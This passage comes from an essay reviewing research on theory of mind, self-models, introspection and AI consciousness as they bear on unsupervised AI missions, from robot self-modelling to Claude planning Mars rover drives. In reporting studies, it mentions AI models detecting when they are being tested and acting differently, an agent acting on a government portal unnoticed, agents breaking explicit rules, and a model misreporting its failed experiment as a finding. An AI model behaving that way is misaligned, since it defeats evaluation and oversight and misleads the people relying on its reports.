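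Part of the gap may come from difficulty with planning rather than a failure to use beliefs, because a model can answer questions one at a time but has to choose actions that satisfy every part of the goal at once. The characters in these tasks are also simple. They go where the model sends them, have no goals of their own, and hold no beliefs that the model has to discover.

### When the other person's beliefs are hidden

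A system on a mission usually has to find out what people think. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, tested this with a game called MindGames. A persuader wants a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The target lacks four facts about the proposals. If it learns the right two, it will choose the one the persuader wants, but if it learns all four, it will choose a different one. The persuader must therefore decide which facts to reveal and which to withhold, based on what the target already knows and cares about.

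The target was a program that chose rationally and answered questions truthfully but volunteered no information. The persuader could see what the target knew and wanted in one version of the game, but had to ask in the other.

When this information was visible, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview succeeded in 78% of games and people in 22%. When it was hidden, people succeeded in 29%, while o1-preview did not reliably beat the 10% that the researchers allowed for luck. This was partly because the models seldom asked for it. People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40% of games, and no language model did so in more than 23%.

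An engineer could tell the model to ask first, which might remove much of the difference. But for an unsupervised mission, someone would have to think of that instruction beforehand.

A follow-up with the later model o3 found the same weakness. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) report that o3 did very well when it could see the target's beliefs and values, but no better than chance when it could not. The researchers then replaced the target program with people, who played the target's role in one experiment and kept their own opinions in another. Rhetoric works on people, though it had not worked on the program, and o3 persuaded more of them than human persuaders did. The difference was statistically significant only when the target's beliefs and values were visible.

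This result counts against the claim that missions require theory of mind, because o3 can succeed at a persuasion mission without the ability that the first experiment tested. Similarly, a supply vehicle that needs a guard to open a gate may get through with a polite and fluent request, regardless of what it has inferred about the guard. It would do worse with a guard who opens the gate only after hearing certain facts.

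### Unclear instructions and watching robots

A system may also have to infer what its own commander wants. In Saad and colleagues' instruction task, a simulated person tries to reach a gem behind locked doors and asks an assistant for help. In one scenario, the person walks up to a red door and says "Can you get the red key?" The gem is behind both that door and a yellow one, so a good assistant brings both keys. Of the 20 scenarios, eight had clear instructions, six had incomplete ones and six had ambiguous ones.

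Saad and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3, along with 52 people. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 performed about as well as the people, but only when given seven worked examples, while the people had seen two. The result is still good evidence that a language model can fill gaps in an order when the surroundings are simple and it can see where the person is heading. This ability is close to the "understanding higher-level intent" that British doctrine called for in 2011.

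*Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) is an earlier and much more sceptical study. The researchers asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 how a human observer would see a robot's behaviour, such as whether the observer would understand why the robot tucks in its arm and crouches before it moves, or could tell where it is going. A robot could use such answers to choose movements that people find easy to follow.

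The models did very well on the 20 basic situations, but their answers got much worse when Verma and colleagues added details that should have made no difference. In one demonstration, the robot wore a label denying that its intentions were clear, in print too small for the observer to read. Verma and colleagues called the apparent theory of mind an illusion. Both models date from 2023. Given De Haan's results, current reasoning models would probably resist many of these distractions, but they still make mistakes when a detail depends on what the observer can see.

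### Agents with and without a theory-of-mind step

None of these tests compares the same agent with and without a step that infers what others think, so they don't measure how much theory of mind adds to a plan.

In "Hypothetical Minds" (2024), Logan Cross and colleagues built an agent that uses a language model to propose explanations of another player's strategy in plain words. The agent uses each explanation to predict the player's next moves and keeps those that predict well. It clearly outperformed earlier language-model agents and agents trained by reinforcement learning in a range of competitive and cooperative games. When the researchers removed parts of the agent, they found that checking and refining the explanations, as well as proposing them, was important for success in the complex games. However, many of the explanations described strategies, such as "always plays rock", that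 a model of behaviour alone could represent just as well.

In 2023, Huao Li and colleagues had teams of GPT-4 agents search for bombs in a text game and defuse them. Teams whose agents kept a written record of their beliefs finished in about 12 rounds on average, compared with 28 for teams without such records. But each agent's record mostly described the state of the task, such as what it had found and where, so better notes could explain the improvement without any theory of mind.

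Later studies had mixed results. In "Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents" (2025), EunJeong Hwang and colleagues found that simply prompting models to write down mental states between turns of a conversation helped them reach their goals. Chunjiang Mu and colleagues reported in 2026 that this kind of step can also hurt, since two agents that reason about each other to different depths may coordinate worse, much as a de Weerd player does when it overestimates its opponent. Saad and colleagues cite an experiment with human partners in which theory of mind improved understanding but not the team's results.

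Any added step also makes a model write more before it acts, and this alone often helps. Riemer and colleagues tested both ordinary step-by-step reasoning and a prompt that has the model first predict its partner's move, so the two can be compared directly. The table gives regret per round for Llama 3 against partners that always make the same move. In the Battle of the Sexes, both players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does.

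| Method | Rock-paper-scissors | Battle of the Sexes | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.44 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| Reason step by step | 0.21 | 2.48 | 0.89 |
| Predict the partner's move, then choose | 0.26 | 1.61 | 0.55 |
| Receive the partner's actual next move, then choose | 0.24 | 1.34 | 0.84 |
| Simple learning program | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

In rock-paper-scissors, predicting the partner helped, but no more than ordinary reasoning did. It helped more in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Battle of the Sexes, both methods did worse than answering directly. The fourth row shows that even with perfect information about the partner's next move, the model played far worse than the simple program. Its main problem was therefore in using the prediction, which a better theory of mind would not have fixed.

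SimpleToM supports the same conclusion. When Gu and colleagues reminded GPT-4o of its own answer about what the character knew and told it to reason about mental states, its accuracy rose from 49.5% to 93.5% at predicting behaviour and from 15.3% to 94.7% at judging it. The model had already inferred what the character knew but needed a prompt to apply that knowledge. The content of the added step probably matters here, although the comparison does not fully separate its effect from that of the extra reasoning.

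Chung and colleagues gave Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options instead of writing text, its own predictions about mental states and measured how much its later answers improved. Most of the gain came from merely seeing a related question. The predictions themselves helped on some tasks but not others.

Adding a theory-of-mind step therefore often raises success, sometimes by a lot, and occasionally lowers it. Researchers have seldom shown that the knowledge of minds caused the change. To test this, they need to compare the step with one of the same length about something else, such as the layout of the rooms. None of these results suggests that an agent without the step must fail.

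### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

Sceptics say that a model that passes theory-of-mind tests by matching statistical patterns does not understand anyone. One can reply that, for a mission, only reliable prediction matters. Riemer and colleagues take this view of theory of mind in general. They argue that an agent without an explicit model of others can behave in any way that an agent with one can.

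That reply holds only if the learned pattern is reliable, and a learned pattern can fail in new circumstances, as the rule about the guard's radio did. Suppose relief workers have moved a supply point from a school to a bridge while some evacuees were away. A model that makes Claude's mistake about the flower will predict that the evacuees will return to the school, because they did not see the move. But if the evacuees can see the lorries at the bridge from the road, they will go there, and the vehicle will wait for them at the school.

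Ying and colleagues tested models on games with rules that were probably new to them. People watched a player cross a maze of locked doors to reach a gem, and judged which gem the player wanted. In the basic game, each key opens one door of its own colour. In the variants, a door needed two keys, a key could be reused, or a key opened only doors of a different colour. A small language model turned each description into an explicit model of the maze and the player, and a separate program then ran Bayesian inverse planning on it. This combination matched people's judgements better than the much larger o3 did. Without the planning program, the small language model matched them significantly less well.

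This is the best evidence here that an explicit model of a rational agent helps in new situations, as Cuzzolin expected. However, Ying and colleagues measured agreement with people, who can be wrong about what a player wants, and o3 is no longer a leading model. The result still shows that an engineer can put the theory of mind in a separate program instead of the language model. The same approach could address the weakness about perception, because a vehicle with a map can calculate which places are visible from the road.

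Slater and colleagues also placed the same goals in a hotel, a hospital, a wedding reception, a military base and a government building to see how much success depended on the setting. GPT-5's success rate typically varied by about 5 percentage points between settings, and people's by only 1. Slater and colleagues suggest that models may rely more than people do on associations between words. The evidence for this is weak, because with 120 tasks in each setting, chance alone could produce differences of around 4 points.

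A planner could cope with unfamiliar cases by slowing down or asking for help if it recognised them, but a model's reported confidence is not yet a dependable way to identify them. Chung and colleagues looked at the answers to which Jev gave a probability of at least 90%. Fewer than 2% of these answers were wrong on a set of questions drawn from conversations, but 35% were wrong on SimpleToM.

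## What machines know about themselves and what it does for their plans, 2006 to 2026

A planner can be wrong about itself as well as about other people. Livingstone's hand-written model of Deep Space 1, for example, had gaps. Since 2006, roboticists have built machines that learn models of their own bodies. More recently, researchers have tested what language models know about themselves.

### A robot that worked out its own shape

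In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that started without knowing how its parts fitted together. It had eight motorised joints, a sensor on each joint and two sensors for the tilt of its body. It worked out its shape by repeating a loop:

1. It made a movement, at first a random one, and recorded how its body tilted.
2. It generated 15 candidate models of its body and adjusted them to fit all the tilts it had recorded.
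3. It searched for the movement whose result these models disagreed about most, and made that movement next.

After 16 movements, the robot used its best model of itself to simulate ways of walking, then walked with the best gait it found. When it lost the lower part of a leg, it resumed modeling itself and found that the limb was shorter. It then planned a different gait that kept it moving forward.

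The researchers compared 30 gaits planned with the model against 30 random sequences of movements. Only the planned gaits carried the robot forward, but random movement is a weak baseline. The team did not test a fairer one, a robot that learns to walk by trial and error without a self-model. They estimated that such robots needed hundreds or thousands of physical trials, whereas theirs made 16 physical movements and ran about 250,000 simulations. Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover can't risk huge numbers of trials, because it might damage itself further or fall off a cliff.

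The team also compared ways for the robot to learn the model. A robot that chose its movements at random got the layout of its body right in seven or eight of 30 experiments, depending on the version. One that looked for movements on which its models disagreed got it right in 13, still fewer than half. After the damage, its average error about the length of the broken leg was 2.2 centimetres, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 for the random versions. The robot could not check its models against its body, but when they disagreed more, they also tended to be less accurate, so their disagreement gave it a rough measure of how good they were.

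However, a robot can recover from damage without diagnosing it. "Robots that can adapt like animals" (Cully et al., 2015) describes a six-legged robot that found a new way to walk within two minutes of being damaged. It had earlier used a simulation of its intact body to build a large collection of gaits, and after the damage it tried a few promising ones until it found one that worked. It still depended on a self-model, but the model did not have to be updated to reflect the damage.

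### Self-models from a camera

Engineers still write most robots' models by hand. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) points out that these models become less accurate as robots wear out or are damaged.

Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, trained a model to predict whether a given point in space would be inside the robot's body at given joint angles, a more general question than Bongard's. Its predictions were accurate to about 1% of the robot's workspace, but it needed five depth cameras. Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022), in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, used only one camera, mounted on a 12-joint robot that learned to predict its own movements and could detect damaged parts.

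In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson used one ordinary camera to take 12,000 small pictures of an arm with four joints as it moved through its whole range. A neural network learned to predict the picture from the joint angles, which required it to learn the arm's three-dimensional shape.

The arm then used this model to plan. It traced a spiral in the air without equations from its designers, and it found a path around obstacles by checking whether its predicted body would overlap them. When Hu and colleagues replaced one link with a bent one, the mismatch between the pictures and the predictions revealed the damage. Further training on new pictures corrected the model. The researchers measured recovery by how well the predictions matched the pictures again, which is good evidence that the self-model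 was accurate but weaker evidence that the arm could perform its tasks again.

### What a language model is and where it is

A language model has no body to film, but an agent built on one still needs to know, for example, whether it can send messages, which files it may change and how often it fails. It may know some of these things and not others. *AwarenessBench* (2026) compared 18 models with three groups of people and found that the models tended to lag behind people in self-awareness and in monitoring their own thinking. Some of these abilities did not improve in step with the models' overall scores.

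Rudolf Laine and colleagues' Situational Awareness Dataset (2024) tests whether a model knows what it is and what situation it is in. Its more than 13,000 questions ask models, for example, to recognise text they wrote, predict their own behaviour, or say whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. All 16 models in the original study did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on some tasks.

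Later studies have concentrated on whether models can tell tests from real use. They usually report the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), an earlier study of 1,000 transcripts found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. *EvalDetectBench*'s own experiments, with 12 models and 13 sets of tests, gave scores above 0.75.

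A vehicle hardly needs to recognise a test in order to plan a delivery, but this ability matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to let a system act alone. If a model can recognise a test, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave on a mission. In an Anthropic study of Claude's internal activity, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, suppressing internal signs that the model had recognised a test sometimes led it to show harmful tendencies that had not appeared before. It is also dangerous for an agent to mistake a real mission for an exercise, since it may then see no reason to be careful.

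### Knowing whether a task will succeed

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then compared the estimates with the results. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could do from those they couldn't.

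To measure what overconfidence costs, the researchers offered each model a series of nine contracts. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if its program worked and lost $1 if it didn't. They chose tasks that a model had a 50% chance of completing, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, the same as declining them all. A model that predicted its own successes perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

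GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failures and earned roughly nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious, but no better at telling which tasks it could do. The models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates, so most of the loss came from errors in the estimates. Llama 3 had the reverse problem in rock-paper-scissors, where it played badly even when it knew its partner's next move.

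Barkan and colleagues gave models 499 software repairs and asked them to estimate their chance of success after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The researchers had expected the models to judge themselves better as they got to know a task. Models that could reason at length before acting did no better than the others.

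Newer models are also overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of command-line tasks and 15 on a harder set. For the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 38 and 41. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks were 77% confident on average, but they succeeded at only 31% of the tasks. By the end, their average confidence was still 65%. The best models of late 2026 may do better, since the more capable Claude models in Barkan's first experiment were less overconfident.

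*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent that has already committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticising it. The same study found that agents state too much confidence, but that their stated confidence is still useful for ranking tasks by how likely they are to succeed. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) trained small programs to predict an agent's success from the model's internal activity, and these outperformed methods based on the agent's output. An engineer could therefore give an agent a better estimate of its chances without teaching the language model to report them.

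### When to try and when to ask

Suppose a supply vehicle reaches a flooded road. Getting through is worth 10 points and getting stuck costs 10. Asking an operator for another route is worth 4, because it causes a delay. If the vehicle's chance of getting through is *p*, the value of trying is:

> 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

This is more than 4 only if *p* is above 70%. A planner as overconfident as the agents in *Last Step Matters* might estimate its chance at 77%, expect 5.4 points and drive into the water. If its real chance is 31%, trying is worth −3.8 points, which is 7.8 points less than asking.

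Overconfidence does no harm if the real chance is 75% and the planner believes it is 95%, because it should try in either case.

Now suppose that the vehicle can get through 90% of the time on half of the flooded roads and 10% of the time on the other half:

| Planner | Easy roads | Hard roads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes its chance is always 80% | Tries, 8 | Tries, −8 | 0 |
| Knows only its true average, 50% | Asks, 4 | Asks, 4 | 4 |
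| Knows its chance on each road | Tries, 8 | Asks, 4 | 6 |

Most of the gain comes from knowing the average, which an engineer can supply from a record of past attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved similarly when it began to decline more contracts. Telling easy roads from hard ones adds 2 points and stops the vehicle from asking when it doesn't need to. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) describes a recent test, HiL-Bench, that rewards agents for asking selectively when something blocks their progress.

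A vehicle on an unsupervised mission has no operator to ask, so its alternative to trying might be to turn back. If turning back is worth nothing, the vehicle should try whenever its chance of success is above 50%. A planner that estimates a 77% chance when the true chance is 31% still makes the wrong choice.

This does not make accurate confidence a requirement. The overconfident vehicle still gets through most of the easy roads, and a designer can limit the damage with a rule such as "never enter water deeper than the axles". But accurate confidence is more valuable on a long mission, because one bad decision can prevent all the remaining work.

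### Trained habits

A model can also pick up habits that nobody has described to it. In "Tell me about yourself" (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as taking financial risks or writing insecure code, without naming it. When asked about themselves, the models could often describe the behaviour. One model trained on insecure code described the code it wrote as insecure.

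A language model's awareness of its own behaviour need not involve anything like looking inward. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small change to a model was enough to produce this awareness, and that adding one fixed pattern to the model's internal activity reproduced the full effect. The pattern differed from subject to subject, which suggests that the models had learned separate facts about themselves rather than a general way of examining their own behaviour.

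A system's descriptions of its own behavior could help people decide whether to deploy it. They would help the system plan only if it acted on them, for instance by keeping more fuel in reserve because it tends to take risks. Theory-of-mind tests have shown that models can state something correctly and then fail to use it.

### Reports on internal states

A language model may describe its own thoughts convincingly just because it was trained on many people's descriptions of theirs. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released in 2025) tested such reports by altering the model's internal state and checking whether the reports changed too.

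The model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations when the prompt asked about bread and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its mind, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

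At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the word in about 20% of trials. A trial counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never reported one. The same patterns did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to say yes does not explain its reports.

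Most trials failed. In one, with the pattern for "ocean", the model denied noticing anything but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey did not explain the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, two of 50 trials suggested that it had recognised the injection. Lindsey also warns that the model may invent details in its reports, such as how a thought feels.

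Another of the experiments is more relevant to missions. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's answer where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" before that point, the model accepted the word as intentional. It seems to have compared the word with some trace of what it had been about to say. An agent that could do this reliably could notice false entries someone had added to its log. McCarthy had also wanted robots to know their own intentions, but for a different reason.

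*Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced the basic finding in a model that anyone can download. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the ability to the stage of training in which models learn to prefer some answers to others. Before that stage, a model reported injections about as often when there were none as when there were some. When the researchers removed the internal pattern behind refusals from a version of Gemma 3, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Training models to deny having thoughts may therefore hide some of what they can detect.

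Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the models may notice only that something is unusual. They added trials that left the model's activations unchanged but used the prompt to tell it that it was obsessed with a certain subject. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injection in these trials. The models could not reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injection, even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer. The researchers could not run this test on the Claude models Lindsey tested, and they do not conclude that language models cannot introspect.

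A planning agent can benefit from even a general sense that something is wrong, but its next step should depend on the cause. If a false message has misled the agent, it should stop trusting the sender. If its own memory is faulty, it should restart or switch to a backup. An agent that mistakes a memory fault for a false message may stop trusting its commander.

### Whether any of this needs experience

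Arend Hintze equated self-awareness with consciousness when he divided AI into four types. In *Being You* (2021) and later work, the neuroscientist Anil Seth separates intelligence, which is doing the right thing at the right time, from consciousness, which is having experiences. The two go together in people, but Seth thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive, in which case machines could become far more intelligent without it.

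The evidence on self-models fits Seth's view better than Hintze's. Hu's arm detected its bent link just by comparing pictures, and the flooded-road calculation needs only the probability of success, which a record of past attempts can provide.

But it is hard to rule out that some self-monitoring machines are conscious. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues published a report on how to assess this. As Scientific American's *If AI Becomes Conscious, Here’s How We Can Tell* explains, they assumed computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. They then drew up a list of indicators from six neuroscientific theories. They concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barriers to building one with the indicators.

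*Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, a later account of the method, treats the indicators as evidence that should change our estimate of how likely a system is to be conscious, rather than as a test to pass. Some of them, such as monitoring the reliability of one's own perceptions, would also be useful to a planner. An engineer who adds such abilities only to improve a mission may therefore also make the machine a better candidate for consciousness.

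The best argument that consciousness helps with planning comes from global workspace theory. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes the brain as a collection of specialised systems that mostly work without awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared "workspace", where all these systems can use it, which lets them combine in new ways for new tasks. On this view, being conscious of something just means the information has entered the workspace.

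In experiments, people and animals can learn that one signal goes with another without being aware of the link if the signals overlap, but they need awareness if a second or two separates them. Planning requires holding information for much longer than that.

Anthropic's researchers found something similar to a workspace in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for internal patterns that represent words the model is ready to say, whether or not it says them. When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the patterns for 9 and then 7 appeared. In another test, they replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model was reading a Spanish text. The model then gave the franc instead of the peseta as the old currency, but it kept writing in Spanish, which it could do automatically. When they suppressed these patterns, the model still wrote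 fluently but struggled with complex reasoning.

Nobody designed the model to have a workspace. Dehaene and Naccache conclude that it emerged in training because it is useful for flexible planning, and that brains and machines may both arrive at this solution.

Butlin and Long, with Derek Shiller and Dillon Plunkett, replied in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection Anthropic invited. They rely on philosopher Ned Block's 1995 distinction between phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness. Information is access-conscious if a system can use it freely in reasoning, speech and action. Butlin and colleagues consider the Anthropic results the most significant evidence of consciousness yet from studies of language models' inner workings, but remain very uncertain whether the models experience anything.

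The distinction weakens the argument about planning. Suppressing the workspace also removes information the model was using to reason, so the model would do worse whether or not it had ever felt anything. To show that experience helps, someone would have to remove the experience and leave the information in place, and nobody knows how to do that.

Dehaene and Naccache would reject this test, because they think the apparent extra problem of experience will disappear once science explains how conscious information is processed. If they are right, a flexible planner with a full workspace would be conscious to some degree. Its designers would not have to add anything beyond the workspace to make it conscious, so engineers who disagree about what consciousness is can build the same planner.

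The requirement would also apply less widely than the claim about missions suggests. Remote Agent planned by searching through possible activities, and the Anthropic experiments show only how one kind of language model reasons. Dehaene and Naccache themselves list large differences between Claude and a person. Claude has no body, no lasting memory of its conversations, and little activity when nobody is prompting it.

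### If the requirement did mean consciousness

If a mission did require phenomenal consciousness, any machine able to carry it out would have experiences. If some of these felt good or bad, the machine could have interests of its own, and its owners would have to consider those interests as well as its usefulness.

The ability to suffer would undermine one of the main reasons for sending machines at all. An army can order one of Arkin's robots to wait under fire, and a space agency can leave a rover to freeze when its work is done, because neither machine loses anything that matters to it. If these machines could suffer, both decisions would be much harder to justify, and so would training methods that put thousands of copies through repeated failure and then delete them.

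Rejecting the requirement does not completely settle the moral question. Butlin and colleagues describe two ways a workspace might matter morally. It might produce phenomenal consciousness, or access consciousness might matter morally in itself. In the second case, a machine could deserve some consideration even if it felt nothing. Few people would raise this concern about a vehicle with a fuel gauge and a map, but more would about a language model that can report on and redirect some of its own reasoning.

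Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* that experts do not know whether advanced AI systems will soon be conscious, and that society will not know either. People could treat beings that can suffer as expendable, or make sacrifices for machines that can't. This uncertainty is a good reason not to aim for consciousness when a tested self-model is enough for the task. A fire service that hesitated to send a robot into a burning building because of what it might feel would lose much of the robot's benefit.

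## Missions and long tasks carried out with little supervision, 2025 and 2026

By 2025, people were giving AI systems work that lasted hours or days, including planning drives on Mars, proving theorems and finding targets in war. These cases are a more direct test than exams of whether general AI needs theory of mind and self-awareness to carry out missions without humans. But few of them were fully unsupervised, so any conclusion has to account for what people still did.

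| Case | Who set the goal | Who made the plan | Who could stop it | Whose minds mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perseverance's drives on Mars, December 2025 | NASA engineers | Claude, with corrections by engineers | Engineers, before they sent the commands | Nobody's on Mars |
| AI Space Cortex, a robot arm in a NASA laboratory, 2025 | Researchers | The system | Researchers | The operator's, if an instruction was vague |
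| Computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, August 2026 | One Anthropic researcher | Dozens of Claude agents | The researcher | Hardly anyone's |
| Ukrainian drone attack on Russian airfields, June 2025 | Ukraine's security service | Ukraine's security service | Pilots, until jamming cut the link | Russian guards' and commanders' |
| OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI researchers | The agent | OpenAI, which noticed only in August | OpenAI's and the portal's owners' |

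### Driving on Mars and digging in a laboratory

According to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December along routes planned by Anthropic's Claude, a language model. Human drivers had planned the routes of NASA's Mars rovers for the previous 28 years. Claude planned the two drives using orbital images and a map of the slopes.

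Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how Claude and the engineers planned the route. The engineers gave Claude the data and experience they had collected over years of driving. Claude built a route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised it, and wrote the commands. The engineers tested these on a simulated rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, then reviewed the plan themselves and made only minor changes. They divided the route more finely at one narrow corridor because pictures from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly. During the drive, Perseverance used its own navigation software to steer around obstacles.

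The engineers had to approve these drives, so the drives were supervised. But the engineers' correction was about sand, and Claude could have made it with another photograph. Any understanding of people in the plan came from the drivers' experience, which presumably reflects how much risk they are willing to take with the rover.

*AI Space Cortex* (Touma, Daş and colleagues, 2025) describes software for a future lander on an icy moon such as Europa, tested on a robot arm at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In one run, the system photographed the ground, and a language model rated seven possible places to dig. The arm pushed a probe into the promising ones and scooped its sample where the probe sank deepest, 6.7 centimetres compared with less than 2 millimetres at any other site. The run took 8 minutes and 40 seconds, with no human intervention.

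In another run, the researchers secretly turned the arm's last joint by about 30 degrees while its sensor kept reporting the old position. The software compared the readings with a model of the arm, as Livingstone had done on Deep Space 1, and stopped. It then moved the arm through 38 positions, watched where the scoop ended up, and estimated the error well enough to finish the job in 39 minutes. This run was less independent than the first because someone had to order an extra movement by hand before the fault became visible.

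None of the system's parts models anyone's beliefs. It would need to infer the operator's intentions only when instructions are vague, such as an order to be "more aggressive" in choosing sites for the next 72 hours. Someone who gives that order probably accepts a few wasted scoops but not a broken arm. The system has preset modes, named conservative, curious and adventurous, that reduce this guesswork. It also relied on GPT-4o running on a remote server, whereas a lander on Europa would have to carry its own model.

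Stahl (2025) wrote in *Exploration on autopilot* that every active space mission still relied on human control, although NASA's DART probe had commanded itself throughout its final approach to an asteroid in 2022. Stahl attributed this reliance to the difficulty of testing autonomous software and, perhaps more, to how space agencies work. Mission operators had raised much the same worries about Remote Agent in 1999.

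### A proof by dozens of agents

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, but nobody had rewritten the whole argument so that a computer could check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents did this in 11 days. They proved about 30,000 smaller theorems in the process. The researcher Tianyi Peng set the goal and occasionally told the agents which part to speed up. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives the dates of the run as 7–17 August 2026.

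Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. This looks like a social failure, and making each agent better at working out what the others knew and intended might have helped. Peng instead moved the project to a platform that kept a shared map of the theorems and how they depended on one another. Agents used the map to choose what to prove next, and could search plain descriptions of what the others had already proved, so they no longer had to guess. The platform also made checking faster, so the map may not account for all of the improvement.

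This task required little reasoning about other minds. The goal was exact, so no agent had to infer what Peng wanted, and Lean, the program that checked the proof, accepts or rejects each step regardless of what anyone believes. The result is therefore strong evidence that AI agents can carry out a very long plan with little supervision, but almost no evidence about plans whose success depends on people.

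### Where long research tasks go wrong

Ordinary office work has less exact goals. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65% of the standards Epoch would apply to an employee. Newer models took the test in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the full standard on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

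"Any task" is less harsh than it sounds because it covers only tasks the models have not mastered. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because an earlier model usually did it acceptably on the first try.

A few of the shortfalls were at least partly social. When Hong and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.1 for a graphic in Epoch's style, it produced one with too much information to communicate effectively. Deciding what to leave out requires predicting what a reader can take in. In November, the models also struggled to pick out the key findings of their research, a choice that depends partly on what readers already know.

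Other mistakes came from the models' failure to check their own work and had little to do with readers. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. The November models tended to rely on their first attempt and preferred their own output to better work by people.

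*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a Princeton-led study in which agents had six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* adds that the reviewers, who had written the original papers, gave the results 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were scoring, and two papers are a small sample. The models also dated from before autumn 2026 and were not the best now available.

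*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents dropped their most ambitious aims on the first day and never fundamentally changed course. They had instructions to use their $3,000 and could see how much they had spent, yet neither spent half. Their own reviewing tools found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. They also broke explicit rules about paper length and exploration time.

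So the agents had much of the information that a good self-model would contain but did not act on it. Language models likewise fail to act on information they have about other people's beliefs. The reviewers also complained about dense, over-hedged prose. A better sense of the reader might have improved the writing, but clearer prose would not have fixed the experiments.

### Drones that fly on and plans that come faster

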